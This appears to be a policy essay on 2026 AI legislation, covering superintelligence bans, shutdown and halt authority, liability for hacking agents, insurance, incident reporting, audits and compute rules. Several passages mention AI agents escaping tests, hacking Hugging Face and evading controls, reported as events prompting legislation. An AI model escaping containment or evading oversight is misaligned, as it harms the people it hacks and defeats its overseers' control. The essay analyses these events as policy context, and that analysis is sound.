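Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to prohibit some models altogether through their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), which still listed the bill as unintroduced on 16 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and other reports confirm that they unveiled the legislation on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* instead says that they introduced it on 3 September.

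The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need the department's approval before release. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The scope of the ban depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might include models already on sale. By 23 September the definition covered an AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Crowell & Moring list more concrete criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter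 secured systems without permission. Some 2026 models can do both, so it matters a lot whether meeting a single criterion is enough.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. A pause would also be hard to maintain if other countries continued development. The sponsors hope to address this with export controls and international agreements.

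Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored that bill, plans a narrower one called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. The bill targets one route to catastrophe early, but an inspector would have to decide when a model that helps engineers write code becomes capable of improving itself.

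The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown order is useful if the developer still controls the computers running the model, but it can't recall stolen weights. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, any shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk would need to go through the commerce secretary, unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly provided otherwise.

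The executive branch has relied on voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is not enforceable in court.

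| Measure | Whom it binds | Trigger | Where it acts | Strongest sanction or order | Frontier model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Release, an incident or a regular deadline | Internal deployment and release | $1 million per violation | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same | Internal deployment and release | $3 million for a repeat violation | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
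| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A regular audit, among others | Internal deployment and release | Civil penalties | Possibly, if an audit exposes a weakness |
| EU duties | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Crossing the threshold and entering the market | Mostly release | Withdrawal from the EU, or 3% of turnover | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Size, an incident or imminent risk | Training, internal deployment and release | Suspension, and prison for defying it | Yes, if the secretary acts |
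| Sanders–Casar bill (not passed) | Any person or company | A model's abilities | Training onwards | Dissolution and 20 years in prison | Yes |
| Khanna's bill (planned) | Developers and their employees | Ability to improve itself | Training onwards | Criminal penalties | Yes |
| Lieu's bill (not passed) | Developers of advanced systems | A catastrophic incident | Mostly use | Shutdown | Only after harm |
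| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Signature | Company management | None | Only if a company chooses |

### What caused these measures

Several events could have prompted these laws and bills, and their order rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Researchers and executives sign open letters, one calling for a pause in training and another for the world to treat extinction risk as a priority |
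| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| Spring 2026 | Illinois legislators pass SB 315, and Obernolte and Trahan release their draft on 4 June |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion on the 16th, and House members introduce the FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts on the 23rd |
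| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill, polls show widespread fear of extinction, and six companies sign the accord |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress, and Trahan changes her bill |

Expert advocacy explains the enacted laws best. SB 1047 was a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and its supporters included an arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down before they started training it, and the bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its threshold, based on size and cost, would miss smaller models that could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their emphasis on transparency shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Large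 parts of that law's wording reappear in the FRONTIER Act.

Popular anger can't explain much of this legislation, because California, New York and the EU acted before the revolt against data centres peaked in 2026. Public opinion may still have made the bills easier to sign. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans.

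But the American laws that passed without strong popular pressure are the weak ones. California's governor vetoed the bill that could have stopped a model, and New York's governor gave up a similar power in negotiations. Expert advocacy seems to have been enough to get disclosure but not to overcome the industry's opposition to firmer limits. This fits Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, and public pressure could still affect how strict later laws are.

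The July incidents explain less of the FRONTIER Act than its date suggests, because Obernolte and Trahan had published most of its ideas on 4 June, six weeks before anyone disclosed the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft included published safety plans, six-monthly audits and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Accounts of the draft don't mention emergency orders, so the sponsors may have added them later. But the Act's printed text dates from 22 July, six days after the disclosure, and its emergency procedure is too detailed to have been written in a hurry.

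The incidents more clearly affected what followed. Sanders's office cited them in support of his bill. In early September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up AI legislation. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, was also a response to the Hugging Face incident.

The September polls came too late to explain the Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors announced ten days before Politico began polling. The polls may have encouraged the potential presidential candidates who published AI plans later that month, but so might the incidents and the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. It is also hard to say why Trump signed the accord. He had called warnings about AI a hoax two weeks earlier, so he evidently responded to some pressure, but the incidents, the companies, the polls and the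 approaching elections could all have contributed.

The elections probably explain the change to floor preemption, mainly by giving more power to Democrats who already opposed broad preemption. Sixteen days after Democrats won the House, Trahan moved towards what her party wanted and away from her Republican co-author. In June, the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, had said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

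### Whether everyday grievances help or hinder

Everyday complaints about AI could crowd out frontier laws if legislators spend their limited time on chatbots and power bills and then tell voters that they have dealt with AI. But widespread anger could also help frontier laws pass, by making officials, employees and companies more willing to support limits that once seemed too risky for them to back.

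Evidence from the states is mixed on whether chatbot laws crowd out frontier laws. California and New York each enacted both kinds in 2025. But in the first half of 2026, chatbot laws spread much faster than frontier laws, perhaps partly because of the exemptions in the December 2025 executive order.

Congress has moved faster on a politically easier bill than on frontier development. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and have regulators protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. No frontier bill has reached the floor of either chamber. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the less contentious parts of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, such as those on research, cleared the House Science Committee in July while the FRONTIER Act waited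 in another committee.

Republican leaders' reluctance probably delayed the FRONTIER Act more than any shortage of attention did, although this looks like substitution. None of those 11 bills reached the House floor either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only one more week in session before the elections.

Catastrophic incidents can also lead lawmakers to propose easy substitutes for stricter laws. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on how organisations should track and monitor their AI agents. Better tracking could prevent some accidents, but the bill provides no way to stop a developer from training or using a dangerous model.

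The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws is some of the best evidence for permission. A late compromise had failed after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, concluded that it would not protect children and artists from technology companies. Her complaint wasn't about frontier models, but it helped preserve states' power to regulate catastrophic risks. The moratorium could have blocked California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed less than three months later.

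Some politicians have also moved from public grievances about AI to limits on its development. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he has called for a pause in AI development. Sanders proposed a data-centre moratorium in March and the superintelligence ban in September, and Casar has proposed a token tax to fund jobs. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

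Lawrence is the clearest example, but he is only one of many candidates who ran against data centres. Gina Hinojosa, for example, proposed a moratorium in Texas, and her conditions for ending it don't include the safety of the models. Sanders and Casar already wanted more control over technology companies, so they may not have needed voters' support.

Employees of AI companies have become more willing to speak publicly. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. But their statements were about extinction and the dangers of superintelligence, not jobs or electricity, so the summer's incidents and their own knowledge explain their support better than public grievances do.

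Companies may also accept some rules more readily. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. The developers' support may amount to permission to legislate, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer one moderate federal law to many stricter state ones.

On balance, grievances seem to have brought frontier bills more sponsors, but not yet votes. There is good evidence that easier bills advance first, but little that they prevent frontier laws from passing later. The 2027 state sessions will be a better test. If the states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 then ignored frontier developers, the argument that easier bills crowd out frontier laws would look much stronger, particularly if Congress had not overridden state rules by then.

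### The lame-duck session and the new Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the start of December, so his timetable looked unlikely, and she will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

The outgoing Congress is more likely to act on chips. After a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China, members want to add export controls to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House support this. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. This would limit compute for Chinese developers without slowing American ones, which might make a slower American pace easier to defend in Congress.

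Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a frontier bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would normally need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill that Obernolte supports therefore has a much better chance than one he doesn't support, even if floor preemption would make the latter better for safety.

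Democrats also have not settled who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep control of the subject. Khanna and Lieu plan to push their own bills. Wiener, who won a House seat in November, wants federal safety standards, independent checks and fines. He first sought much of this in California.

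States can pass AI laws without the president's signature. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and those states can go further than California by giving an official the power to stop a model, unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its original preemption clause.

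## Rules that serve both public grievances and catastrophic-risk reduction

Senator Josh Hawley says he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His main complaint is that companies don't pay for the damage their products cause. But the bill he proposed in response could punish a developer whose agent escapes and hacks someone, which would press developers to fix weak containment, a driver of catastrophe. Several other policies could both address an everyday complaint and reduce catastrophic risk.

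### Liability for hacking by agents

Hacking by AI worries many Americans, but existing hacking law doesn't suit AI agents. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue, but it generally requires that somebody intended to break in. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that an agent that enters a server to finish its task has no intent in the usual legal sense, and the company running it may not know about the intrusion. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the director of the FBI suggested in September that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. That focus would leave out the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

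Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main rules:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

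The developer's duty depends on what the agent can do, so the duty could apply during training and internal testing. In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly have denied knowing about that ability. The outcome of a case would probably have depended on whether OpenAI's test environment was "reasonably secure", a term no statute defines.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act six days later. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. A company hacked by an agent is a third party because it never agreed to use the agent. Neither bill has passed.

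Anger about chatbots has produced a still broader proposal, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the bill's findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. But the bill would apply product liability to AI systems in general, so it could also help someone injured by an AI agent. It would stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. This matters because business customers can't retrain the model, yet Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make them "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

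### Harm too large for a developer to pay

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance.

The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year (0.5% of $1 trillion), so society should want the developer to buy it. But the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, even if it is certain to lose in court. The safeguard therefore saves the developer only $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), and the developer would do better financially to take the risk.

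Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm without proof that it was careless. DT Next's *Product liability* notes that the law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, and that lawmakers once applied it to aviation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply it to catastrophic harm from frontier models. A summary by the institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, says that a developer releasing model weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Victims could win lawsuits more easily, but a developer's assets would still limit what they could collect.

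Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this problem. If the insurer can check the safeguard and lowers the premium to match the reduced risk, the developer gains more from buying the safeguard.

| Insurance the developer must buy | Most that victims could collect | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $3 billion to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
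| $100 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $500 billion | $600 billion | $3 billion | Just |
| $900 billion | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

No insurer is likely to offer $500 billion of cover for a single accident. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes an October discussion of insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. Under that law, reactor owners buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared pool after an accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, or roughly 3% of $500 billion. More than 90 reactors share the cost, whereas there are far fewer frontier developers to share it. Price-Anderson also caps the industry's liability, which would weaken deterrence further.

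Insurance would work much better for ordinary hacking, where losses are smaller and insurers can learn from past claims. For larger risks, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If 100 such accidents happened for every catastrophe, each would have to cost the developer an extra $9 billion to make up for the $900 billion it couldn't pay. The developer could pay that while still in business, but courts might be reluctant to award that much for an intrusion that did little damage.

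Criminal penalties don't depend on a company's assets, and Murphy says the bill's threat of prison is aimed at the heads of large AI companies. But prosecutors would have to prove what an executive knew. A court can also act before a catastrophe by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. The lawsuit combines a complaint about children with a request to limit frontier development, though the court might grant only part of what Florida wants.

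### One duty to report two kinds of incident

A reporting duty could cover both a death linked to a chatbot and an AI agent's escape if it had two triggers. One would be a death or serious injury to which a model may have contributed. The other would be a serious failure of a safeguard, even if nobody was hurt. In either case the developer would report which model was involved, what its safeguards did, when staff noticed the problem and what they changed.

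The report could use the same form, but investigators would need different evidence and skills.

| | A teenager dies after talking to a chatbot | An agent escapes from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Conversations, safety warnings, medical history | Records of the agent's actions, network traffic, test settings |
| Expertise | Psychiatry, child development, forensic medicine | Computer security, model training |
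| Hardest question | Did the conversations contribute to the death? | Could a more capable model do more damage? |
| Reason for secrecy | The family's privacy | Attackers could copy the method |

A developer may also not know that a user has died, because it sees only that the user has stopped writing. Families and coroners would therefore need their own way to report deaths. An AI's escape leaves traces in the developer's systems, though the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did.

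Reporting would help most if it warned others before a larger incident. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI was investigating. If the researchers are right and OpenAI had recognised the problem at the time, a prompt report could have alerted other companies about two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

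Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes fairly close to this combined duty. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require prompt reports of lost control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and "failures of critical safeguards". A chatbot that kept talking after its monitoring software had detected a suicidal user might count as such a failure, depending on how Congress defined the term.

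The threshold for reporting matters a great deal, because an agency that received every possible incident would struggle to find the serious ones. ChatGPT alone receives messages with signs of suicidal planning from huge numbers of people every week, and Florida's complaint alleges that developers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which agents had evaded controls or done something similar.

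Developers and the government could also tell the public more about incidents, as Chris Painter, head of the model-testing group METR, asked them to do at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A short public notice with a confidential technical report would let parents and hacked companies learn what happened without giving attackers instructions.

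### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditors of children's chatbots and auditors of frontier developers could both check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, tests models before launch and reports incidents honestly. But they would need different specialists for each risk, such as a child psychologist to judge whether a chatbot is making a teenager dependent on it, or a security engineer to judge whether a test environment is secure.

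How far people can trust an audit depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay these evaluators. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee.

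The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing before deployment. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the programme would study both loss of control and damage to labour markets. One evaluation would therefore address a route to catastrophe and the public's worry about jobs. A laboratory test can show whether a model evades monitoring, but effects on employment appear only after employers start using it.

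The bill would fine a developer $1 million a day for skipping the programme. At that rate, the developer could deploy a model for 500 days before the fines matched the $500 million computing cost of a frontier training run. The bill would also let the energy secretary demand model weights, which could give thieves another place to steal them from.

Whistleblower protection is cheaper and can uncover problems that a scheduled audit misses. The same employee might know that managers cut short a chatbot's safety testing and that agents escaped from a training run. But whistleblower laws for frontier AI can be narrow. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who disclose dangers from catastrophic risk or violations of that law, so an employee worried about a chatbot's effect on suicidal teenagers might have to rely on general employment law. A broader rule could protect reports of any serious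 danger to life. It would still depend on someone being willing to risk their career, since winning a retaliation case can take years.

### Conditions on data centres

Communities have already made companies accept conditions on water and noise in return for permission to build data centers. To reduce catastrophic risk as well, a government could require the company to report how much compute the site contains and show that any frontier developer using it has passed a safety audit.

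Several bodies could set such conditions, but their powers differ:

- A county or city controls land use within limits set by the state. It can regulate noise and traffic, but a court might find a condition about model testing unrelated to the building.
- A state utility regulator can ask about power demand, which it needs to know to plan the grid. It usually has no mandate to judge AI models.
- A state legislature can widen those mandates or attach conditions to state tax breaks.
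- Congress can attach conditions to federal tax relief and the use of federal land.

Conditions on tax relief are probably the easiest to defend, since no company has a right to a tax break. The value of the relief also roughly limits what a government could demand, because a company would give up the relief rather than meet conditions that cost it more. Under the same assumptions as before, immediate tax deductions are worth about $260 million to a company that buys $10 billion of servers.

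The federal government briefly adopted a policy of this kind. In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 set terms for building AI data centres on federal land. Developers would have had to cover their power costs so that household bills didn't rise, protect their facilities and models, and evaluate the national security implications of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before any company had built a data centre on those terms.

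More recent proposals have mostly addressed residents' complaints. Crowell & Moring describe a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, which would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use. Data centres would also have to meet efficiency and sustainability standards to receive tax benefits. Congress could make those benefits conditional on a safety audit too, but Warner's bill does not. It is unclear whether any state or county has made a permit conditional on AI safety.

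The owner of a data centre often isn't the company that trains models there. The owner can count the chips and name its tenants, but only the developer can describe a training run. Conditions would therefore have to bind both, and a developer could still avoid one state's rules by renting computers in another. The December 2025 executive order exempts data-centre infrastructure, but the exemption might not protect such conditions, because federal officials could argue that a safety condition regulates models rather than infrastructure.

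### Compute reports, taxes and orders to halt

Governments can use compute reporting to learn where someone could train a frontier model. President Biden required it in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners had to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about 12 days (10^26 ÷ 10^20 = one million seconds). Real training is less efficient, so about a month is more plausible.

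A report filed before training starts gives officials time to ask about security, instead of only adding the model to a register afterwards. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing its lower compute threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. Reporting wouldn't lower voters' power bills, but residents could learn from a public version of the report what a local data centre is for. A rule based on compute would also miss dangerous models that need less of it.

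A compute tax could do more for voters because its revenue could pay for retraining or refunds on electricity bills. A tax on training above a threshold would affect frontier development more directly than the levies proposed in response to job loss, but it wouldn't by itself make training safer.

A tax on AI training runs could encourage safety if the government refunded it to developers whose containment and security passed an independent audit. For example, a 20% tax on a $500 million training run would give the developer reason to spend up to $100 million on passing. The government would keep the money only from developers that failed, so the tax would raise less for voters if it succeeded as a safety measure.

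Authority to halt a model addresses catastrophic risk most directly. The main choices are who may give the order, how much evidence they need and how long the order lasts. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model first and hold a hearing afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first, and would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Requiring a judge's approval protects against political abuse but could delay the order in an emergency.

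Even without either bill, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking a suspension, so it might restrict the government's current power as well as clarify it.

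A halt could protect ordinary voters from an attack on a bank or hospital, but it would do nothing about lost jobs or electricity bills, and it might interrupt a service they use. Under Anthropic's draft, officials also couldn't use a halt against a chatbot that encouraged suicide, however many people died.

| Instrument | Grievance answered | Point in the chain | Legal status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
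|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for agents | Hacking | Training to harm | Two federal proposals, neither passed | A developer can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Strict liability with insurance | Hacking and injuries | Training to harm | Model bill for strict liability, insurance only under discussion | Insurers can't cover the largest losses |
| Incident reporting | Chatbot deaths and hacking | Internal deployment to harm | Frontier duties in force in California and the EU | Officials may miss the serious cases |
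| Independent audits | Children's safety | Internal deployment and release | California requires chatbot audits, Illinois legislators passed frontier audits | Developers may pay their own auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden dangers of any kind | Training to use | Some state laws in force | Many protections are narrow |
| Conditions on data centres | Bills, water and noise | Inputs | Trump revoked the federal version in 2025 | Local officials have little power over models |
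| Compute reporting | Secrecy about data centres | Inputs and training | In force in the EU, revoked in the United States | Compute is a poor measure of danger |
| Training tax with a refund | Job loss or bills, through revenue | Training | A hypothetical design | It raises less money as safety improves |
| Authority to halt a model | Hacking and fear of lost control | Training to use | In force in the EU for models on the market, US bills not passed | Officials may refuse to act |

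### Whether one bill can do both

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about jobs and children can create political demand for broader safety measures. A bill that combined these subjects might turn that demand into votes, but each new subject brings new opponents.

Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought it unlikely to pass because parts of the industry and several members of Congress opposed it. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced its frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties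 by mid-November. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft was nearly 300 pages long. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it combined developer liability, a duty of care for chatbots and the repeal of Section 230.

Broad laws are also harder to enforce. The AI LEAD Act's definition of an AI system includes software that uses statistical methods to make predictions, so it could apply to a shop's stock-ordering program as well as a frontier model. Courts can handle that breadth because they hear one injury at a time. An agency that had to audit every system covered by the definition would have little time left for the few developers that could cause a catastrophe.

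A combined bill also gives each side something to trade away. The June draft would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years in return for federal oversight, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that progressives in Trahan's state objected. The White House's framework would let states keep enforcing laws that protect children, but The Fulcrum reports that the framework also opposes holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Such a deal could give parents much of what they wanted, but developers would have less reason to prevent people from using their tools for a biological attack.

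Safety groups might also make the opposite trade, accepting limits on chatbot lawsuits in return for audits of frontier models. Parents would then have fewer ways to obtain compensation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that AI companies are asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposes. If he is right, companies will probably offer to support safety rules in exchange for the exemption.

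Congress could reduce this danger by passing separate bills that share a reporting system and a register of auditors. Each bill could set its own standards and leave stricter state laws in place. But a separate bill on frontier AI might lose the votes of members who care mainly about children or hacking, and would again depend largely on expert advocacy.
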